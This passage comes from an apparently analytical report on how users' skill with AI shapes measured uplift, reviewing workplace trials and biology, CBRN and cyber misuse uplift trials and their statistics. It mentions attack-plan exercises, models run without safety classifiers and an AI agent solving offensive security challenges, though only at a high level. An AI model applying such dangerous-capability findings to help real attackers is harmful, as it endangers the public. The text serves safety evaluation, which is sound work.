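| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by 1.3 points and the overview added less than 0.2 more. On the brand case, the consultants who had received the overview did worst. The difference between 70.6 and 60 per cent is not conclusive, since a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if the overview had no effect. But these consultants finished sooner and wrote more persuasive recommendations. The overview may have helped them get more out of GPT-4 and made them more willing to accept its answers,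 without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also compared consultants by job skill, using their scores on a similar task that everyone had done earlier without AI. On the shoe tasks, AI users from the bottom half improved more than those from the top half. Part of that difference may be regression to the mean. Some people who score badly on one task were unlucky, and they would tend to improve on the next even without AI. The comparison measured how much AI users' scores changed between the two tasks, but did not subtract the change among consultants who had no AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their own data for this problem and found no strong sign of it.

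The consultants had also reported how often they used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with prompting techniques. In the main analysis, Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the answers only as control variables. Adding them moved the estimated benefit of GPT-4 on the shoe tasks from 1.33 to 1.34 points. Because the experiment was randomized, adding these controls should change the estimate little whether or not practised users gained more. Testing whether they did requires an interaction term, which allows the effect of GPT-4 to vary with prior use.

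### When weaker users lose

Weaker workers don't always gain the most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya for five months and randomly gave some a business assistant powered by GPT-4. They could not rule out an average effect of zero on revenues and profits. High performers did just over 15 per cent better with the assistant, and low performers did about 8 per cent worse.

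Otis and colleagues traced the gap to which advice entrepreneurs selected and how they put it into practice, not to the questions they asked or the advice they received. The entrepreneurs had to judge whether a general suggestion, such as cutting prices, made sense for their particular shop. Support agents, by contrast, could send a suggested reply unchanged, and their assistant had been trained on many successful answers to similar questions.

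That judgement depends on business knowledge, so this is mainly a comparison by job skill. But deciding which answers to act on is also part of using AI well, and researchers may be unable to separate job skill from AI skill on open-ended problems like these. A lesson in prompting would probably not have helped the weaker entrepreneurs much, because their questions were not the problem.

### Measuring skill with AI directly

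Few experiments measure how well people use AI and then test whether the more skilled gain more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan did so with students instead of workers. They recruited 179 people at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and asked them to spend three days learning how language models work. They randomly assigned one group to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the other to use any source except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on average and the other group 48.

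Students' "AI interaction competence" significantly predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, while their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as skill at writing precise prompts, checking and filtering the answers, and refining requests. Students who started with little knowledge of the subject gained more than the others, but only if their competence was high. This result is stronger evidence about AI skill than any comparison by job performance or education, and it suggests that uplift rises with proficiency.

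The evidence from Anand and Idan's study is still far from conclusive. They write in one place that students rated their own competence before the experiment, but elsewhere that they inferred competence from behaviour instead of asking students to rate it. If the behaviour was the students' use of ChatGPT during the study, competence would be a post-treatment variable. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at using ChatGPT may have already known more about the subject than the first test captured. In addition, 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and only nine left the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who finished.

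### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR's 2025 trial was smaller but took place in real work, and it recorded participants' experience with AI tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly allowed AI for 136 of the tasks and forbade it for the other 110.

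Each of the 16 programmers worked under both conditions, so differences between people were much less likely to distort the comparison than if METR had split them into two groups.

When the programmers could use AI, most of them chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search and edit files. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time but are now long out of date. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when METR allowed AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent.

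Recordings of the programmers' screens help explain the result. When they could use AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the code changes Cursor generated. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand.

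Job skill had a similar effect to the one in customer support, with AI slowing programmers down more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. One programmer estimated that a task involving a tool they had never used before would have taken three hours longer without AI.

Of the 16 programmers, 93 per cent had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. But nine (56 per cent) had never used Cursor. METR gave them basic live training and checked that they could use Cursor to edit their own code.

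### Was the slowdown a learning curve?

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, argued that people need far more practice than they expect before they benefit from these tools. On this view, METR had measured programmers who were still learning to use them. Willison pointed out that a quarter of those in the study had worked faster with AI, and that the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had one of the best results.

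Becker and colleagues had tested several versions of this idea. Programmers who had used Cursor before the study were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Experience with web chatbots or GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, made no clear difference either. Excluding up to the first eight tasks that each programmer did with AI allowed had little effect on the result, and programmers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours of using Cursor.

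The data initially showed a speed-up of about 25 per cent after more than 50 hours of Cursor use, but it came from a single programmer. After the paper appeared online, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speed-up beyond 50 hours to roughly zero, which removed the main evidence for Willison's explanation.

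Even so, the trial was too small to show that AI skill is unimportant. The confidence interval for the overall effect extends about 18 percentage points either side of its midpoint. If Becker and colleagues had split the tasks in half by the programmer's experience, the interval for the difference between the halves would be about twice as wide. The trial would not have reliably detected a 30-point advantage for experienced users over newcomers. Programmers had also chosen how much to use Cursor before the study, so even a clear difference might have had another cause.

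Rush, one of the trial's leaders, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among programmers with no more experience of their AI tools, so inexperience alone could not explain why METR's result was different. Before the results came in, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked about prompting, which nearly all participants had practised. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial had little bearing on them. Willison agreed that no single factor was likely to explain the slowdown, and ended up stressing how well the programmers knew their own projects.

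Rush also raised a problem with studying highly experienced users. Years of working with AI might make programmers worse at working without it, which would make AI seem more useful even if they had become no better at using it. The support agents are a counterexample, since many of them worked faster during outages of their assistant than they had before they started using it. They had spent months seeing suggested replies based on the best agents' work, whereas a programmer who delegates a task may get less practice at that kind of work. Comparisons between experienced and inexperienced AI users should therefore report how well each group does without AI, as well as the difference AI makes.

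The trial is fairly good evidence that a few more hours of practice would not have removed the slowdown. It doesn't show what an expert user could have achieved, because comparing participants can't measure the value of techniques that none of them used. For example, the programmers typically had the model generate only a few thousand tokens at a time, and Becker and colleagues suggest that running many attempts in parallel and selecting the best might have worked better.

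### Who refuses to work without AI

By the time METR repeated the study, refusing to work without AI had become common. After the first trial, one participant had said they would probably not take part again because they did not want to give up AI for half of their work. METR (2026) reported in February that the second study, which covered more than 800 tasks, had lost both people and tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. An uplift estimate should include tasks like these, where AI saves 90 per cent of the time.

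Suppose AI shortens tasks by 10 per cent for 60 programmers in a group of 100 and by 50 per cent for the other 40. The average saving is 26 per cent. If half of the 40 refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 80 is 20 per cent.

A programmer may gain a lot from AI because they use it well or because they have come to rely on it. Two programmers might both need eight hours for a task without AI and four with it. A year ago, the first needed eight hours either way, and has since become better at using AI. The second needed four hours with AI and six without it, and has since lost practice at working alone. Both now have reason to refuse to join a study that may require them to work without AI. If they do refuse, METR can't tell from their absence whether it has lost a skilled user or a dependent one.

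Refusing to work without AI is not a reliable sign of skill, since people can be enthusiastic about AI without being good at using it. In Anand and Idan's experiment, students who preferred to learn with language models were more competent with them on average, but the correlation was only 0.26. METR's remaining participants therefore probably include some skilled users who didn't mind working unaided. The refusals probably led METR to underestimate the average benefit, but they don't measure how much of the missing benefit came from skill.

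The new recruits' estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning programmers, even though some recruits worked on smaller and newer projects, where METR's earlier findings suggest that AI should help more. Practice could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

### What carries over to misuse trials

The agents, consultants and programmers in these experiments did their usual kinds of work. Even a support agent in their first month had been hired for the job and could see when a suggested reply made no sense. A novice in a misuse trial has much less knowledge to check an answer against. The larger gains among weaker workers therefore don't imply that biology novices would gain more than biologists. Novices have more room to improve, but they may choose badly among the model's suggestions, as the weaker entrepreneurs did in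 Kenya.

The slowdown METR found is an even poorer guide to misuse. The programmers in its study knew their projects so well that the AI often had little to add, whereas a novice might make no progress without help. METR also measured how long people took to complete tasks that they nearly always finished. If a study instead measures whether novices succeed at all, AI could slow every participant down and still produce considerable uplift.

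Workers also learn from quick feedback. A support agent finds out within minutes whether an answer satisfied the customer, and a programmer can run a test. In laboratory work, a mistake may not show up for days, so participants have fewer chances to notice the AI's errors and change how they use it. Skill at checking answers before acting on them might therefore matter more in a laboratory than in an office, although none of these experiments tested that. Prompting skill can also affect the result more with an ordinary chatbot, because users have to write their own prompts, whereas the support agents received suggestions automatically.

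Agents also had months to decide how far to trust their assistant, while a trial lasting a few hours or days captures only the beginning of that process. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of workplace trials, describes a similar trade-off between laboratory experiments, which better isolate how an effect arises, and field experiments, which better capture how people behave in their actual work.

Some lessons about measurement also apply to misuse trials. Programmers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so researchers shouldn't use participants' own impressions to measure uplift. The consultants wrote more persuasive recommendations with GPT-4 even when those recommendations were wrong. Grading written plans in a misuse trial on how convincing they seem could therefore overestimate uplift, particularly among participants who are good at getting polished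 text from a model.

These experiments don't show how much to adjust a misuse estimate for participants' AI skill. Anand and Idan found that more competent students gained more, while METR found no clear difference by experience but could have missed a large one. The students' and programmers' tasks were also very different from those in a misuse trial. To learn how much its own estimate depends on AI skill, a team has to measure its participants' AI skill separately from their knowledge of the field.

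## What misuse uplift trials have found about participants' AI skill

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the most informative misuse trial on this question, because its laboratory trial recorded participants' biology experience and their experience with language models separately. Participants who reported more experience with language models did not clearly gain more from them. But the trial was small for this purpose and experience is only a rough guide to skill, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect of AI skill.

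### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who tried to teach themselves laboratory work between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. Firewalls blocked AI tools for this group, though four people later reported using one. The 77 people in the AI arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

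The researchers set five tasks. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together stood in for making a virus. All the materials were low-risk. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Before randomization, the researchers gave all participants a four-hour course on using language models so that they would have a common baseline. The course covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented answers, and its exercises did not include the study's tasks. The trial therefore estimates uplift among people with some basic training. It can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

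The researchers stratified the randomization by participants' preference for morning or afternoon sessions, only to ensure there was enough laboratory space. They did not stratify by AI experience. If half of the participants were practised users, that share would typically have differed between the two arms by about 8 percentage points by chance. The arms were similar in biology experience and in how useful and easy to use they considered language models, but the paper does not compare their prior experience with them.

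Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control arm (6.6 per cent). With two more successes, the AI arm would have had the higher rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, but the trial produced far too few successes to measure uplift on this outcome precisely.

In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models probably helped somewhat, but the size of the benefit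 is very uncertain.

### Experience and uplift in cell culture

Only cell culture and the warm-up pipetting exercise had high success rates, and the researchers limited their subgroup comparisons to cell culture. They tested whether the effect of AI access varied with several traits and expressed each result as a ratio of odds ratios, the factor by which the odds ratio for AI access changes when a trait rises by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means the trait makes no difference to the effect, and a ratio above 1 means people with more of the trait gain more.

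| Trait | Ratio of odds ratios per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

None of these results is statistically significant. The estimate for AI experience is below 1, which points towards smaller gains for experienced users. If the overall success rates apply to people with average experience, the estimates imply an uplift of about 26 percentage points for someone one standard deviation below average and 1 point for someone one standard deviation above.

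About half of that pattern comes from the control arm, where each additional standard deviation of AI experience was associated with 1.35 times the odds of success, compared with 0.78 times in the AI arm. Firewalls blocked language models in the control arm, so experience with them shouldn't have helped much there. If the association is real, experience was probably a sign of something else, such as skill at finding information online. Either arm's result could also be due to chance, since both confidence intervals include 1.

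Each additional standard deviation in nonverbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success, about equally in both arms, so the trait mattered for success without changing the uplift. Because AI proficiency should help mainly in the AI arm, we would learn little about its effect from a trial that found no difference in uplift by general ability.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

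The width of the 95 per cent confidence interval for AI experience, 0.28 to 1.16, shows how sensitive the test was. Confidence intervals for ratios are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is therefore (ln 1.16 − ln 0.28) ÷ (2 × 1.96), or about 0.36.

The trial could reliably detect a change in the odds ratio for AI access only if the ratio rose or fell by a factor of at least about 2.8 with each standard deviation of experience. A conventional test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for statistical significance plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent). The standard error here is 0.36, so the effect would have to be about 1.02 on the log scale, which is a ratio of about 2.8.

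The table below converts several such ratios into percentage points. It assumes that 55.3 per cent of people succeed without AI, whatever their experience, and that 68.8 per cent of people with average experience succeed with it.

| Ratio per standard deviation | Uplift one standard deviation below average | Uplift one standard deviation above average | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 10 points | 17 points | 7% |
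| 1.5 | 4 points | 22 points | 20% |
| 2.0 | −3 points | 26 points | 48% |
| 2.8 | −11 points | 31 points | 80% |

If the ratio were 1.5, practised users would gain five times as much as unpractised ones, and the trial would miss the difference four times out of five. A trial of the same kind would need about 960 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even if half the users were like Ruth, whose uplift was 5 points, and half were like Tom, whose uplift was 40, the ratio would be only about 2.2, and this test would miss the difference about 40 per cent of the time.

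These chances don't take the results into account. The confidence interval shows which effects fit the results, and its upper end is only 1.16. Taken at face value, the trial is therefore evidence against a steep rise in uplift with reported experience, and calling it "underpowered" leaves this out. The largest difference it allows is between about 10 points of uplift for less experienced users and 17 for more experienced ones.

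### Why reported experience can't settle the question

Experience with AI is not the same as proficiency, and people's reports of their experience may be a poor measure of both. If the correlation between reported experience and proficiency were 0.3, and experience affected uplift only through proficiency, a ratio of 1.16 per standard deviation of reported experience would correspond to a ratio of roughly 1.6 per standard deviation of proficiency. Uplift would then be about 2 points for people one standard deviation below average in proficiency and 23 points for people one standard deviation above. So the interval could exclude a large effect of reported experience without excluding a large effect of proficiency.

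The trial also gave inexperienced users time to catch up. After the four-hour course, participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the average attendance of 37 sessions. Someone who had hardly used a chatbot in June could have been fairly practised by August, so a difference in initial skill that mattered in the first week may have had little effect on whether people ever succeeded. Initial skill could still matter in a trial that lasts an afternoon.

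Cell culture may also be the wrong task for finding an effect of AI skill, because participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it. They struggled more with molecular cloning, where the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials. A skilled user might have contributed more there, for instance by supplying better information or comparing answers from different models. But only 26 people across both arms succeeded at cloning, too few for a useful subgroup analysis.

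A further problem is that the researchers collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had been in their assigned arms for most of a week. The paper gives no separate date for the question about AI experience. If it was part of those surveys, people in the AI arm answered it after up to 16 hours of laboratory work with language models. Reported experience would then be a post-treatment variable, even though the question was about earlier use.

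This could have distorted the comparison in either direction. A participant who had just struggled with the models might have played down their earlier experience, while another might have counted the past week's use as experience. Attitudes to language models were similar in both arms, with an average ease-of-use rating of 3.8 out of 5 in each, so there is no sign of a general shift. But the averages could match even if some people raised their ratings and others lowered them. Asking the question before the training course would have avoided the problem with little extra effort.

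### Prompts, tokens and images

The researchers also looked at how people in the AI arm used the models. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The odds of succeeding at cell culture were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation increase in tokens per session, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes no difference. The number of images people uploaded made no apparent difference, with an odds ratio of 0.95 and an interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

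*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* treats these results as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to more success. That is reasonable, although participants chose how much to use the models. The paper also suggests that using the models effectively may require more prompting expertise than participants had. The usage figures don't particularly support that idea, because they would look the same if the models had no more useful advice to give.

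Forty per cent of the AI arm uploaded no images to OpenAI's or Google's models, although the course had covered this useful feature. Some of them may have uploaded images to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens. The Claude records did not include uploaded files, so the figure may overstate how many people neglected the feature. Uploading more images is also not necessarily a sign of skill, since people whose experiments are going badly have more reason to ask for help with them.

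Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, likewise wrote in a post for METR (2026) that more data would probably be needed to know whether uploading images helps. Righetti also wrote that trials like this one measure a combination of a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it. A trial could underestimate what the same model will eventually enable, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

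### Poor advice and poor use

Before the trial, models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology, so the small uplift surprised many specialists. The researchers offer two main explanations. One is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The other explanation is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have, in which case novices more skilled at using them would have gained more.

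These explanations overlap, because the same failed experiment can result from a gap in domain knowledge or a gap in AI proficiency. A novice who accepts a wrong answer may not know enough biology to recognize the mistake, or may not be in the habit of checking what a chatbot says.

The cloning task provides some evidence that the models' errors limited participants' results. People in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than people in the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models had often recommended the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also found frequent model errors in the participants' conversations, including wrong DNA fragments and an unsuitable assembly method, in cases where a 2026 model gave correct advice. Those participants had asked and received wrong answers, so asking more often would not necessarily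 have improved their results.

A user's skill can still matter when a model gives wrong advice. Everyone in the AI arm had access to models from three companies and could have used one to check another's answer. The trial did not measure how many of the wrong answers a proficient user would have avoided or caught.

Participants' opinions of the models don't show which explanation is right either. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. The researchers attribute the decline to the models' limitations, because both arms reported similar frustration and effort. But someone who used a good model badly would also become disappointed with it.

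Errors by the models probably explain much of the lack of uplift in cloning. The evidence that participants' lack of AI skill held them back is weaker. Experienced participants showed no clear advantage, so the argument rests mainly on general plausibility. In its summary of the trial, Active Site recommends repeating such studies regularly to follow changes in both AI capabilities and user skills. A repeat that used only the newest models and new participants couldn't separate the effects of these two changes.

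### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Each participant had two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein.

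Three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm completed all three days at the first attempt. If AI access made no difference, at least three of the four successes among the ten participants would still fall in the AI arm about one time in four. After two attempts, four people in the AI arm and three in the control arm had succeeded. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI arm and two in the control arm. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift but acknowledge that the pilot was too small to establish it.

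The paper reports no measure of participants' familiarity with AI. The researchers did not screen for it or describe any AI training, though they encouraged people in the AI arm to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode. With only five people in an arm, one or two practised users could have greatly influenced the result. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a public notice about the project, describes the participants only as nonexperts.

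Staff also supplied some of the skill. When participants got stuck, a specialist could help them continue, for example by helping them write another prompt without directly giving away the next step. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, which was useful in a pilot, but the results don't show what five novices could have achieved with ChatGPT on their own. The specialists helped people in both arms, and the paper does not report how much help each person received.

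The researchers' observations of people using AI are arguably more useful than the success rates. In preparatory sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could listen, speak and see the laboratory through a camera. Many found it distracting and returned to text. It also frequently told them to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid these problems, but participants complained that its long answers slowed the work down. A proficient user could have asked for shorter answers, but that would not have prevented the errors about the button.

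The Los Alamos researchers conclude that future studies should focus on describing how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. Watching participants could reveal skills that a question about past use would miss, such as noticing that an instruction doesn't fit the machine they are using. But a developer who needs to know how much a model raises success rates still has to compare enough people. The researchers also expect most future trials to recruit college students, whom they assume will already know a fair amount about AI. A short test before the trial would show whether that is true.

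### Amazon's trial and what developers report

Amazon went further and used participants' AI experience to form its trial groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. More than 2,000 people registered and completed a survey that asked about their experience with language models. The researchers then tried to give each group a similar mix of experience levels.

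One group wrote hypothetical attack plans without the model on the first day and revised them with its help on the second. Another group worked only without the model, and a third had it from the start. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones people had written with AI. The researchers required a clear improvement both in plans written from scratch with AI and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and when researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

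Balancing the groups made it less likely that one had an unusually large share of experienced users. But it doesn't show whether those users gained more, and Gupta and colleagues report no results by level of experience. This is a missed opportunity, because their trial was more than three times as large as Active Site's and they had already collected the necessary survey answers. Each group had only 35 to 49 people per type of threat, so an analysis would need to combine the four types to have much chance of finding a difference.

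The missing breakdown matters because Amazon's criteria use average scores, and an average can fall below the threshold even when some users exceed it. Suppose the threshold is an improvement of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a fifth of participants are practised users who gain 20 points and the rest gain 4, the average gain is 7.2 points and the model passes. If half were practised users, the average gain from the same model would be 12 points, above the threshold. The published results don't show whether anything like this happened in Amazon's trial.

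Comparing people's first plans with their own revisions removes differences in general ability, but not differences in AI proficiency. Proficiency can help only on the day when people have the model, so it still affects how much they improve. Also, no group spent a second day revising plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra four hours.

Amazon restricted how much participants could know about the subject. In most areas, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues argue that including people with more expertise would inflate the measured effect. In a randomized comparison, however, expertise raises scores in both groups and need not increase the difference between them. AI proficiency affects measured uplift more directly, but Amazon set no minimum or maximum for it.

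| Trial | Measured AI experience | Trained participants to use AI | Used AI experience in assigning groups | Reported uplift by AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Yes, by self-report | Yes, four hours before randomization | No | For cell culture only |
| Los Alamos | None reported | None reported, but staff could help with prompts | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes, in the registration survey | None reported | Yes, to balance the groups | No |

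None of the three studies describes selecting participants by how well they used AI. Active Site and Amazon asked about experience, which is easier to collect than a test score but less informative.

Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had eight to ten people per condition and found improvements of 2.53 and 1.70 times respectively. If half of a population are practised AI users, two groups of nine drawn from it without balancing for experience would typically differ by about 24 percentage points in their share of such users. This difference could account for some of the apparent gap between two models. A developer could address this concern by reporting each group's experience with AI in one line of the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

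Researchers don't yet seem to routinely consider participants' AI experience when they compare trials. Gupta and colleagues summarize ten earlier studies by subject, sample size, design, statistical method, result and model, but not by participants' AI experience. They also note that no developer's report had met all the criteria of STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests in chemistry and biology.

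Two studies published in 2024 were done when few people had much practice using language models. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. RAND, a research organization, had 15 teams plan hypothetical biological attacks and found no significant effect from models available in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Both the models and their users have changed since then, so these results are a poor guide to current uplift.

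### Cyber trials

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the largest cybersecurity trial discussed here, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The randomized trial had 157 participants attempt a series of security challenges, to measure how much AI helps people who are below the level of expert hackers. "Expert" here refers to skill at cyber operations, not at using a chatbot.

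AI access produced no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands and react to the results. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour.

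The second test used newer models as well as an agent, so better models could account for much of the difference. The results therefore don't show that the people in the first trial were the obstacle. To find out how much the participants' skill mattered, the researchers would have needed to run the original models on the challenges, or give the original participants the new agent.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that AI has made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The agent's results make that plausible, because an agent does much of what a skilled chatbot user does. It can read an error message, try again and check the result without a user pasting in the message. However, the researchers ran the agent themselves, and a novice would still have to choose a suitable tool, set it up and describe the goal. With such an agent,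 the difference between Ruth and Tom might shrink, or it might arise in those earlier steps instead. Testing this would require a trial that gives the agent to both kinds of user.

Cyber researchers have a more specific way to ask about AI experience than a general question about chatbot use. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) asked 41 participants how many security challenges they had solved with AI, and separately recorded their competition experience. Counting completed tasks is more concrete than asking people to rate themselves. But people who know a lot about security will solve more challenges with any tool, so the count reflects domain knowledge as well as AI proficiency. A trial that used this count would need to compare people with similar security experience before attributing a difference in uplift to their skill with AI.

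## People with a model compared with the model alone

Researchers can often give a model the same test they gave their participants and use its score as the model-alone baseline. If the model scores higher alone than people do with its help, something it could have supplied did not make it into their answers.

In the script trial with equal numbers of people like Ruth and people like Tom, 62.5 per cent of the AI arm succeed on average. If the model fixes the script 90 per cent of the time when a researcher sends it the script, the error message and the payments file together, the AI arm's success rate is 27.5 percentage points below that of the model alone. The gap would be 10 points if everyone were like Tom and 45 if everyone were like Ruth.

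When a model alone does better than people using it, the participants would have done better, on average, by pasting in the whole problem and copying out the reply, provided they had the whole problem in a form they could paste. Poor skill at using AI widens this gap, but the gap can have other causes, so it doesn't by itself show that participants were unskilled.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

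*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, made this comparison on computer-based biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English, film and psychology worked through questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the web. Another 47 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models. Most of these participants did a single long task, and the longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

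Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A success rate of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, a success rate of about 18 per cent.

The models often scored higher still on their own.

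| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

On the molecular biology test, novices using several leading models scored about half as high as a model could score alone. All the novice scores in the table come from the ten participants who took the written tests, so one or two people with unusually good or bad habits could have shifted the novice score in every row.

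The result on Humanity's Last Exam gives only limited support to the researchers' suggestion that conversation with a model adds most on less structured questions. They used only 18 questions from this test, with one participant on each. The participants' score of 0.278 would be five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's 0.211 would be about four. The researchers stopped collecting data on the test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

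To see how participants worked, the researchers used language models to label their notes and reflections. About 83 per cent of those with model access tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking may have lowered some of these novices' scores, because someone who knows little biology can easily reject a correct answer.

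The paper concludes that participants didn't get the best available help from the models. Scale Labs adds in its summary that risk depends on both what models can do and how effectively people work with them. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the study didn't measure AI proficiency, so it can't show that more proficient participants would have closed the gap.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

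*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study at Oxford, shows more precisely where the loss occurs. It recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants played invented patients, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They named the medical conditions they considered relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), all now long out of date. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

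| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose an action about as well as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Access to the models therefore produced negative uplift in naming conditions, a task on which the models alone scored nearly 95 per cent.

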